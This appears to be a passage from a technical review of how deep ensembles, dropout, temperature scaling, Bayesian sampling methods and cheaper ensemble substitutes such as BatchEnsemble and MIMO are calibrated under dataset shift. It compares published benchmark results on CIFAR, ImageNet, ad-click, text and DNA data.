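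Temperature scaling shows most clearly that good calibration on clean data does not carry over to shifted data. It still helps under heavy shift, but the relative improvement is smaller where calibration errors are larger. On CIFAR-10, its ECE is 61% below the plain network's at the lower quartile but only 38% below at the upper quartile. On ImageNet, the reduction shrinks from 46% to 21%. This is about what one would expect, since the method fits a single constant to clean images.

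The ensemble's lead in ECE depends on how strong the shift is. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, its ECE of 0.031 is worse than that of dropout (0.021), temperature scaling (0.022) and even variational inference (0.029). On ImageNet, dropout also has a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile. Ovadia and colleagues' claim that ensembles were consistently best across metrics is therefore too strong for mild shifts. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) offers a possible explanation: averaging makes predictions less confident, which improves calibration only if the individual networks are overconfident. On lightly damaged images, averaging may make the ensemble underconfident. The ECE can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

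At the CIFAR-10 median, dropout and the ensemble are only 0.003 apart, and their order could change with another variant of the ECE, a problem that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also describes. By the Brier score and the NLL, the ensemble is clearly ahead:

| Median across corruptions | CIFAR-10: Brier | CIFAR-10: NLL | ImageNet: Brier | ImageNet: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
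| Plain network | 0.425 | 1.120 | 0.733 | 2.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.871 | 0.726 | 2.837 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.771 | 0.754 | 3.046 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 1.086 | 0.723 | 2.858 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.823 | – | – |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 1.158 | 0.766 | 3.504 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.653 | 0.667 | 2.446 |

The Brier scores here are summed over classes, not averaged. The paper lists the CIFAR-10 NLL quartiles in reverse order, with the largest value in the lower-quartile row, so only the NLL medians are safe to quote.

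Dropout's results on ImageNet are mixed. Its median ECE of 0.043 is less than half the plain network's, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. Its probabilities matched its accuracy better but separated the classes less well, and the loss in separation outweighed the gain in calibration. One of the NeurIPS reviewers noticed that dropout and last-layer variational inference trailed the plain network on ImageNet even at the lowest intensity of shift, and suspected poor tuning. Ovadia and colleagues replied that they had kept the network size fixed for a fair comparison, and that dropout may need a larger network. ImageNet was also the one dataset for which they did not search for good settings. It is therefore unclear from the benchmark whether dropout is a poor choice for ImageNet or was just set up unfavourably.

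On CIFAR-10, the last-layer methods had an ECE close to the plain network's or slightly worse, and Ovadia and colleagues write that both methods did worse on shifted images. But on ImageNet, last-layer dropout was somewhat better than the plain network by ECE, Brier score and NLL. Ovadia and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a more flexible Bayesian model, as the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, but it did no better than the last-layer methods that needed less computation.

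Temperature scaling produced the highest entropy when the CIFAR-10 networks received images of house numbers, which belong to none of their ten classes. This is a limited advantage, because a temperature above 1 also makes correct predictions less certain. The ensemble also had high entropy on the house numbers, and it was more accurate on the damaged images.

### Is the ensemble better only because it is bigger?

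An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the extra weights alone explained its success. As a control, Ovadia and colleagues trained plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 with twice as many filters, the small pattern detectors that a convolutional layer moves across an image. Under medium and heavy shift, these wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than networks of the original width.

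The wider networks showed no improvement at all, which makes size an unlikely explanation for the ensemble's advantage. They were still smaller than the ensemble, however. Doubling the filters in every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each filter also receives twice as many inputs, so a single network would need a little over three times as many filters to match ten networks. But if size were the main cause, one would expect even a smaller increase to bring some improvement.

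The researchers also varied the number of networks, using images with increasing Gaussian blur. On CIFAR-10 the Brier score kept improving up to 50 networks, but five brought most of the gain, and returns diminished beyond five on ImageNet as well. To see where the gain came from, they split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} + \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution}$$

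Reliability measures calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better. Uncertainty depends only on how common each class is, so no method can change it. Resolution rises as a model's predictions better separate cases with different outcomes. Blur can worsen a classifier's reliability by making its probabilities misleading, and its resolution by making them less informative.

All these corruptions are artificial. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested more realistic shifts, such as a change of medical scanner, and ensembling was still among the most effective methods.

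### Scrambled ad records

The ad-click data come from a public competition by the advertising company Criteo. The task is to predict whether a user clicks on an ad, given 13 numbers and 26 categories. There are 37 million records, and about a quarter are clicks. To create a shift, Ovadia and colleagues randomized each category value with a fixed probability. At a probability of 50%, an average of 13 categories per record are randomized. They describe this as a rough imitation of what happens when categories appear and disappear over time.

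A model that always predicted "no click" would be right about 75% of the time, so they reported the AUC instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen click a higher score than a randomly chosen non-click, and guessing gives 0.5. By this measure and by the Brier score, the ensemble was ahead at most levels of scrambling. Its calibration was less convincing:

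| Median across levels of scrambling | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.097 | 0.385 | 0.788 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.391 | 0.829 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 0.373 | 0.577 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.100 | 0.379 | 0.600 |
| Variational inference | 0.254 | 0.512 | 7.479 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.127 | 0.396 | 0.633 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.100 | 0.366 | 0.552 |

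The ensemble's ECE of 0.100 was no better than the plain network's 0.097, and dropout had the lowest value. Once more than about 60% of the category values were random, dropout also had a better Brier score than the ensemble, because the ensemble's resolution fell fastest. By reliability, the ensemble was better calibrated than the other methods over most of the range, but by ECE it was in the middle. Unlike ECE, reliability squares the gaps between stated and actual frequencies, so a few large gaps count for more than many small ones.

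These scores are poor in absolute terms. A model that ignored the record and always predicted a 25% chance of a click would get a Brier score of about 0.375 and an NLL of about 0.56. At the median, the plain network is worse on both, and the ensemble is only slightly better. The networks could still rank records by how likely a click was, but a company that used their probabilities directly, for example to decide how much to bid for an ad, would have done about as well with the overall click rate.

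Temperature scaling made all three scores worse than the plain network's in this test. This would happen if the network was slightly underconfident on the held-out records, because the fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise the confidence of predictions that the scrambling had already made too confident. Snoek and Nado warn more generally, in their summary for Google's blog, that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". The paper's tables support this for ad clicks but not for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where the scaled network beat the unscaled one at every quartile of the ECE and the Brier score.

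Variational inference failed. Its scores are the same at all three quartiles, so scrambling the input barely changed its predictions. Its ECE of 0.254 and Brier score of 0.512 are roughly what a model would get by predicting "no click" with near certainty for every record.

### Posts and DNA from unknown classes

For the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on posts from ten of the 20 newsgroups in a standard collection. The plain network classified 95.5% of new posts from these groups correctly. They then mixed new posts from these groups with posts from the other ten groups or with text from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection made for language modelling. They call the posts from the other newsgroups "shifted", but this kind of shift is harder than blurring a photograph, because none of the ten answers the classifier can give is right.

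Most methods had the highest entropy on the unrelated text and the lowest on posts from familiar groups, as hoped. The other newsgroups were more difficult because their posts resemble the training data. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on them, and it gave the best accuracy at a given confidence threshold. Temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty on these posts. Both last-layer methods made more confident errors than the plain network, especially on the unrelated text.

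The DNA test is the closest to a real application. Ren, Liu and colleagues built its dataset for *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), and several of them also worked on the benchmark. The aim is to identify bacteria from fragments of DNA, for instance in the blood of a patient with sepsis. A classifier can only name bacteria that were known when it was trained, and Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences belong to species not yet known. They therefore divided the data by date of discovery. The ten training classes were known before 2011, and the 60 unknown classes in the test were discovered after 2016. Each input is a sequence of 250 bases, a common output length for sequencing machines.

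Ovadia and colleagues' classifiers were right on about 80% of sequences from the ten known classes. On a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, the ensemble again gave the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling. But fewer than 65% of the ensemble's predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right, whereas at least 90% would be right if the model were calibrated. The ensemble's accuracy on these predictions would be higher in a sample with fewer unknown bacteria.

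Ren and colleagues used AUC to measure how well confidence separates known from unknown bacteria, where 0.5 again means guessing. A single classifier reached 0.634. Averaging five raised this to 0.682, ten to 0.690 and twenty to 0.695. As with the photographs, most of the improvement came from the first five networks, and adding more would probably not produce a good detector. Unknown bacteria that were genetically further from the training classes were generally easier to detect, but this correlation was only 0.277 for the ensemble of twenty, so even a bacterium quite unlike anything in the training data could get a confident label.

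## Why ensembles do well, and what replaces them

Averaging the five members of a deep ensemble helps more under shift than methods built to represent uncertainty about the weights, even though the members differ only in their random seeds. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) offered an explanation six months after the benchmark appeared, and later work has supported it but also found limits to it. Ensembles also need a lot of compute and memory, so several groups at Google looked for less demanding methods with the same benefits.

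### Different starts lead to different functions

The training loss is like the height of a landscape with one direction for every weight. Training moves downhill from a random starting point, and the landscape has many low regions of about equal depth. Fort and colleagues suggested that each ensemble member ends up in a different low region and computes a different function, while dropout and variational inference draw all their samples from around a single solution.

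Different weights don't guarantee different functions. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Fort and colleagues therefore compared both the weights and the predictions of pairs of networks. For the predictions, they used the fraction of the $N$ test images on which two networks name different classes:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_n;\theta_1) \neq f(x_n;\theta_2)\bigr]$$

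Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the class that a network with weights $\theta$ predicts. An inaccurate network disagrees with others more often because it makes more errors, so the researchers divided $d$ by the network's error rate. If two networks each classified 90% of images correctly among ten classes and made independent errors, they would disagree on about 19% of images, which gives a normalised value of about 1.9. Real networks trained from separate initialisations stay below this limit.

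The experiments covered three networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and larger tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Snapshots from a single training run were similar in weights and predictions. Networks trained from separate starts had almost perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed much more often. Fort and colleagues then sampled around trained networks in four ways: they moved the weights in random directions, applied dropout, or drew new weights from one of two Gaussian distributions fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. Some of these samples lay far from the original weights but still gave similar predictions. At equal accuracy, networks from separate starts disagreed more than samples from any of the four methods, and the gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

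Earlier researchers had found that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained solutions. Fort and colleagues built such a path and found that the predictions changed along it while accuracy stayed fairly constant, so models with equal loss can behave differently.

Disagreement between networks matters most under shift, because averaging networks that agree doesn't lower their confidence. Fort and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the networks' predicted probabilities differed. This divergence equals the disagreement term $I$ from the entropy split, up to a constant factor. It was highest for separate starts, by a wider margin on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones. On images of house numbers, it was 0.384 for separate starts, 0.155 for random directions and 0.034 for the simpler of the two Gaussians.

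The evidence about variational inference is indirect, because Fort and colleagues sampled around ordinarily trained networks and did not train any network variationally. They also found that ensembles improved further when each member was an average over samples from around its solution.

### Would one larger network do as well?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, five researchers at Columbia University asked whether an ensemble offers anything that a larger single network with equal test performance does not. They start from an identity for the Brier score. If $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, then for any input

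$$\text{average Brier of members} - \text{Brier of ensemble} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}_m\,[\,p_{m,k}\,]$$

The right-hand side measures disagreement and is never negative, so disagreement always makes the ensemble better than its average member, including on shifted data. The researchers dispute only that disagreement helps in a way a single network cannot match.

They first checked whether disagreement responds specifically to unfamiliar data. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ and split the ensemble's uncertainty into the networks' average uncertainty and the variance above. For example, three networks that give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 have an average uncertainty of 0.152 and a variance of 0.303, which sum to the ensemble's 0.455. As Fort and colleagues had found, disagreement was higher on shifted images. But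 among images with the same average uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same on familiar and shifted data. Disagreement rises under shift because the individual networks are uncertain about more of the images.

In a second test, they compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the ordinary test set and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. Both also improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the new one. One would expect about the same correlation between two ensembles of equal quality.

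Finally, they plotted performance on shifted data against performance on ordinary test data for many single networks and ensembles. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks in accuracy, NLL, Brier score and a calibration error based on squared gaps. They could not run this test with ECE because a network's ECE on ordinary data barely predicted its ECE on shifted data.

These results seem to conflict with the control in the 2019 benchmark, where doubling the filters of a single network improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium and heavy shift. But the Columbia researchers chose their network because it matched the ensemble on clean images, while Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width without checking for a match. A fixed increase in size can fail to help even if some other large network would match the ensemble. The benchmark also used artificial corruptions, while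 the main Columbia results come from newly collected photographs, with corruptions mostly in the appendix.

A third comparison comes from Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*. They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a version with twice as many filters, and an ensemble of four networks of the original width:

| ImageNet | One network | One wide network | Ensemble of four |
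|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 76.1% | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| ECE, clean | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| Accuracy, corrupted | 40.5% | 45.0% | 42.1% |
| ECE, corrupted | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.051 |
| NLL, corrupted | 3.20 | 3.10 | 2.99 |

The wide network was more accurate than the ensemble on both clean and corrupted images, but its ECE on corrupted images was almost three times as high. The wide network was already poorly calibrated on clean images, so this doesn't refute the Columbia result. But a developer who replaces an ensemble with a larger network of equal accuracy may lose much of the calibration. Temperature scaling, which Havasi and colleagues did not apply here, could probably recover some of it.

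They also ran the opposite experiment on CIFAR-10, with an ensemble of four networks that each had half the usual number of filters, and so about a quarter of the weights. This ensemble's ECE on corrupted images was 0.089, compared with 0.153 for a single normal network and 0.087 for an ensemble of four normal ones. The small ensemble had about as many weights in total as the single normal network, so total size cannot explain its lower ECE. However, the normal network was unusually wide for CIFAR-10, so its designers could narrow it without losing much accuracy.

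Together, these experiments suggest that a larger single network can match an ensemble's accuracy more easily than its calibration. The Columbia researchers still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model, because training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

### BatchEnsemble: shared weights with small changes

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, reduced the storage cost by letting all members share most of their weights. Suppose a layer has $a$ inputs, $b$ outputs and a weight matrix $W$. Each member $i$ also has a vector $r_i$ with one number per input and a vector $s_i$ with one number per output. The member's weights are

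$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top})$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The weight from input 3 to output 7, for example, is the shared weight times the third number in $r_i$ and the seventh in $s_i$. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need four million weights in this layer, while BatchEnsemble needs one million shared weights and 8,000 extra numbers.

The program multiplies the layer's inputs by $r_i$, applies $W$, and multiplies the results by $s_i$, so it never has to build the matrices $W_i$. Different rows of a batch can therefore belong to different members, and the program trains all members at once by giving each a share of every batch. At prediction time, it copies each input once per member and averages the resulting probabilities.

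In a 32-layer network, a four-member BatchEnsemble needed 10% more weights than a single network, compared with 300% more for a full ensemble. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 78.3% for a single network, 80.3% for BatchEnsemble and 81.0% for the full ensemble. The gain in calibration was less consistent. On CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble reduced the ECE from 3.3% to 2.4%, almost as low as the full ensemble's 2.3%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE only from 9.3% to 8.9%, while the full ensemble reached 6.8%.

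How much time BatchEnsemble saves depends on the hardware. Wen and colleagues report that a BatchEnsemble with four members ran three times as fast as four separate networks, because a processor with spare capacity can handle the copied inputs in parallel. On the chip that Havasi and colleagues used, BatchEnsemble took 2.55 milliseconds per image and four separate networks took 2.54. Training can also take longer. Each member sees only part of a normal batch, so Wen and colleagues made 50% more passes through the data.

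### MIMO: several subnetworks in one

Havasi and colleagues wanted several predictions from a single run of one network. Other researchers had found that they could remove 70% to 80% of a trained network's connections without losing accuracy, which suggested that one network has room for three or four. Their method is called MIMO, for multi-input multi-output, and changes only the first and last layers:

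1. The first layer takes $M$ images at once, and the last layer gives $M$ separate predictions.
2. In training, the program picks the $M$ images independently at random, and each output must name the class of its own image.
3. At prediction time, the program enters the same image $M$ times and averages the $M$ predictions.

Each output predicts the label of one image, and the other images contain no information about that label, so training pushes the output to ignore them. In a network with two or three inputs, Havasi and colleagues found that almost every internal unit responded to only one of the images. The network had split into separate parts, and their predictions differed about as much as those of independently trained networks. When all outputs shared one image during training, their predictions were nearly identical.

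The change adds about 0.03% to the number of weights and hardly affects prediction time. Training takes more computation, and Havasi and colleagues describe the total as comparable to an ensemble's. The subnetworks also have to share the network's limited capacity. On CIFAR, results were best with two to four subnetworks, and the 50-layer ImageNet network was too small even for two independent ones. On ImageNet, the researchers fed both inputs the same image with a probability of 0.6 during training, which let the subnetworks share some features.

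The table compares the methods in Havasi and colleagues' experiments. MIMO has three subnetworks on CIFAR and two on ImageNet, and the other ensembles have four members.

| | Time per CIFAR image (ms) | Accuracy, clean CIFAR-10 | ECE, corrupted CIFAR-10 | ECE, corrupted CIFAR-100 | ECE, corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.63 | 96.0% | 0.153 | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| BatchEnsemble | 2.55 | 96.2% | 0.129 | 0.191 | 0.110 |
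| MIMO | 0.64 | 96.4% | 0.112 | 0.129 | 0.106 |
| Four half-width networks | 0.82 | 96.3% | 0.089 | 0.111 | – |
| Full ensemble | 2.54 | 96.6% | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.051 |

On CIFAR, MIMO gives a large part of the ensemble's improvement with almost no increase in prediction time. On ImageNet, MIMO was more accurate than a single network, but neither it nor BatchEnsemble was better calibrated under corruption. The half-width ensemble had a lower ECE than MIMO and BatchEnsemble on both CIFAR datasets and took only 30% longer per image than a single network, so splitting a wide network into narrower ones is a serious alternative to the more elaborate methods.

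### Varying the training settings

A third approach gives the members different hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed an expensive version and a cheap one. The expensive version, the hyper-deep ensemble, works as follows for $K$ members:

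1. Train many networks with randomly chosen settings. The larger experiments used 100.
2. Build an ensemble of size $K$ by repeatedly adding the network that most improves the score on held-out data.
3. Retrain each of the chosen settings from $K$ random starts.
4. Apply the selection procedure again to this new collection.

With a 20-layer network on CIFAR-100, four members chosen this way reached 74.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.049. An ordinary deep ensemble with the best single setting from the same search reached 72.6% and 0.059. On CIFAR-10, the two ensembles performed almost equally. After the search, the method needs at most $K^2$ additional training runs, or 16 for four members.

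The hyper-batch ensemble, the version that needs less computation, builds on BatchEnsemble. It makes the shared weights depend on each member's settings and learns weights and settings together in one training run. It has about twice as many weights as BatchEnsemble and takes about twice as long to train. For the 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, it reduced the ECE from BatchEnsemble's 0.039 to 0.017 without changing accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its average accuracy was similar to that of the other ensembles, but its worst results were typically better than BatchEnsemble's.

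### Does disagreement explain the calibration?

The cheaper methods make it possible to test the explanation by Fort and colleagues. If an ensemble's calibration comes from disagreement, a substitute whose members agree should be calibrated about as badly as one network. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found such a case. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per method and tested it on the most severe corruptions:

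| CIFAR-10, most severe corruptions | Accuracy | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 55.8% | 0.323 | – |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, four passes | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble, four members | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its calibration was only slightly better than a single network's. On house numbers, it was no better than a single network at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. In a small digit classifier, its members almost always predicted the same class, and their weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

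Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations available to separate networks. This restriction alone would not make its members similar, because a small set of weight combinations can still produce very different functions. MIMO's subnetworks, for example, share one network but disagree about as much as separate networks do. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of similarity than the proof.

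They are also limited to small networks. Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 375 passes through the data, compared with 75 here. The disagreement they measured fell between that of dropout and that of a full ensemble. The starting values may also matter. Wen and colleagues set the members' vectors to random plus and minus signs, which makes the initial networks very different, while Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian around 1, which keeps the networks closer together. With the 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues measured a normalised disagreement of 0.79 for BatchEnsemble and 1.39 for a deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble's ECE was still slightly worse than a single network's, at 0.039 compared with 0.035.

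In the table, ECE falls steadily as disagreement rises, as the explanation predicts. But the Brier identity already implies that averaging members that agree gains nothing, so BatchEnsemble's failure shows only that an ensemble needs disagreement to improve on its members, not that good calibration requires it. Hyper-batch ensembles cut BatchEnsemble's ECE by more than half, while normalised disagreement rose only from 0.79 to 0.82. One likely reason is that their tuned settings include label smoothing, which directly discourages extreme probabilities during training. The results fit both Fort and colleagues' account of why ensembles improve on their members and the Columbia researchers' view that another model could reach the same quality without disagreement.

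The study also casts doubt on how much training time BatchEnsemble saves. When every member trained on all the data, BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for four separate networks and 15 for one. It still stored far fewer weights than the four networks, 11.2 million instead of 44.7 million.

### Ensembles of language models

The choice between several networks and one larger network has come up again in training language models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how best to train when text is scarce but computing power is not. They used only 200 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights. With strong penalties on large weights, the loss kept falling as single models grew, and the fitted curve approached a limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large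 model. For ensembles of models with 300 million weights each, the estimated limit as more models were added was 3.34, or 3.27 after tuning for large ensembles. Three such models together already had a lower loss than the 3.43 limit for a single model.

The limits are extrapolated from a few model sizes and up to five ensemble members, but the result for three models was measured directly. The advantage also depends on member size, since ensembles of the smallest models had a worse estimated limit than single models. Increasing both the size and number of members gave the lowest estimated limit, 3.17.

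This is evidence that a larger network cannot always replace an ensemble, at least when data are scarce and training is conventional. But Kim and colleagues also trained a single model with 300 million weights on a mix of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size and 3.32 for the ensemble. One small network can therefore hold most of what the ensemble learned, though ordinary training on the original text did not produce such a network.

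Kim and colleagues measured loss on held-out text from the same source as the training data, and accuracy on science, common-sense and mathematics questions. The loss is a negative log-likelihood (NLL), so it is affected by calibration on familiar text, but they did not test calibration under shift. They also averaged the models' raw scores instead of their probabilities, which can give more confident predictions when members disagree. It is therefore still open whether ensembles of language models would keep the calibration advantage that Ovadia and colleagues found for image classifiers.

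## Bayesian sampling, distance and density as alternatives

Variational inference did well only on MNIST in the 2019 benchmark, and Ovadia and colleagues blamed optimisation difficulties. Over the next two years, researchers drew weights directly from the posterior to test whether a more accurate approximation would do better. They found that accurate sampling helps on familiar data but can make a network less robust to shift. Others tried to measure how far an input lies from the training data, either inside the classifier or with a separate model of the inputs.

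### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled weights with a procedure that resembles ordinary training, except that the program adds random noise to every step. The weights therefore never settle. If the steps are small enough, the program visits each region of the weights about as often as its posterior probability requires. The researchers saved the weights at intervals and averaged the predictions of the resulting networks. They also sampled from sharpened and flattened versions of the posterior:

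$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A value below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the most probable weights, as if each training example were counted $1/T$ times. This temperature changes the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling.

On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network reached 88.2% accuracy at temperature $T = 1$, while a single network with ordinary training reached 92.2%. Lowering the temperature below 0.1 improved accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the averaged networks did better than the single one. A text classifier for film reviews also did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. This is awkward for Bayesian theory because a temperature below 1 in effect counts the data more than once, and the theory gives no reason to do so.

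Wenzel and colleagues first suspected their sampler, so they tested it on a small artificial problem where $T = 1$ had to be the best temperature, and it correctly found this. They also estimated that $T = 1$ would still be worse with infinitely many samples. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because each network drawn at random from it assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to just a few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

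Adlam, Snoek and Smith argued in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) that the usual priors overestimate the noise in the labels. The labels in CIFAR-10 are good enough that asking five more people to label the same photograph would add almost no information. Cooling the posterior weights each label as if several people had confirmed it, which may be closer to what researchers believe about the data.

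Data augmentation is another possible cause. The training program randomly flips and crops the images, so the network sees many versions of each one, but the formula for the posterior counts each image only once. After removing augmentation and replacing a normalisation step that mixes information between images, Wenzel and colleagues measured 87.1% accuracy at $T = 1$ and 87.8% at the best cold temperature, with practically the same NLL at both. They considered augmentation an unlikely explanation because their text classifier used none and still did better at cold temperatures. But on CIFAR-10 the advantage of cooling had shrunk from at least four percentage points to less than one, so augmentation probably accounts for most of it there.

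Researchers were still working on the question in 2024, when *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* cited work on underfitting and on how benchmark makers select images.

### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a slower but more accurate sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior probability is high:

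1. Push the particle in a random direction.
2. Follow its path over the surface in many small steps, computing the gradient on the entire training set at each step.
3. Accept the end point or return to the start, with a probability that corrects the errors from dividing the path into steps.
4. Save the weights and push again.

If HMC runs for long enough, the saved weights are a correct sample from the posterior. For CIFAR-10, each path took 70,248 steps. Izmailov and colleagues made three independent runs, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Together, the runs took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips. Wenzel and colleagues trained their ordinary network in 200 passes, so the same computation could have trained about 300,000 such networks. Izmailov and colleagues intended HMC as a reference for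 judging other methods and do not recommend it for practical use.

The table shows their accuracy results for a 20-layer network. The corrupted column averages over all types and intensities of corruption, and "agreement" is the share of corrupted images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC.

| | Accuracy, clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
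|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Noisy-gradient sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | – |

On clean images, HMC was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks. On corrupted images, it was six points less accurate than the ensemble and no better than a single network, which beat it at high corruption intensities. Variational inference therefore lost some accuracy on clean data because it approximates the posterior crudely, but crude approximation cannot explain poor performance under shift, where variational inference beat HMC, which approximates the posterior far more accurately. The ensemble's predictions also matched HMC's more often than those of variational inference did, although many researchers regard ensembles as non-Bayesian.

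HMC was somewhat better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar classes. Its confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. A method can therefore be good at detecting unfamiliar classes but bad at classifying damaged images from known classes.

None of the networks in this comparison used data augmentation, which explains why the single network is so much weaker than the one in the cold-posterior study. Ordinary training with augmentation reached 92.2% in that study, higher than HMC's 89.6% here. HMC's advantage on clean data therefore holds when the methods use the same training data, but a developer who can use augmentation might not see it.

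Izmailov and colleagues also reran the earlier group's code and found that the cold-posterior effect on CIFAR-10 disappeared without augmentation. Their own film-review classifier had its best accuracy and NLL at $T = 1$. This contradicts the earlier text result, but they used a much narrower prior and a different sampler, so it is unclear which change caused the difference.

No test can prove that such a sampler has covered the whole posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalyzed the published samples and found that accuracy on some corruptions differed by up to 8% between the three runs, far more than within a run. The runs had apparently explored different regions. But average accuracy on corrupted images varied by only about one point between runs, so this variation would not explain a six-point gap to the ensemble.

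### Why Bayesian averaging can fail under shift

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are always black, which means they have the value zero. A unit in the first layer computes

$$a_j = \phi\Bigl(\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Bigr)$$

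where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $b_j$ is a constant and $\phi$ is usually a function that replaces negative values with zero. If $x_i$ is zero in every training image, the weight $w_{ij}$ never affects a prediction, and the data contain no information about it. Its posterior is therefore identical to its prior, and a correct sampler gives it a random value.

This does no harm until noise makes the edge pixels grey. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 and noise raises 100 edge pixels from 0 to 0.4. The sum inside $\phi$ then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.5 \times 0.4 \times \sqrt{100} = 2$. Because of $\phi$, the effect of these changes on the unit's output does not cancel when the program averages over many sampled networks. If the sum would otherwise be zero, its average stays at zero, but the unit's average output rises from zero to $2/\sqrt{2\pi}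 \approx 0.8$, so later layers receive a signal unrelated to the digit.

Ordinary training searches for the most probable weights, which maximise $\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w)$. With a Gaussian prior, the second term penalises large weights. This pushes the weights of the edge pixels towards zero, and nothing in the data counteracts it. When noise turns these pixels grey, the network multiplies them by almost zero, so they barely affect its output. The members of a deep ensemble are all approximate solutions to the same problem, so their average is protected too. This protection depends on the penalty, because without it the unused weights would keep their random starting values.

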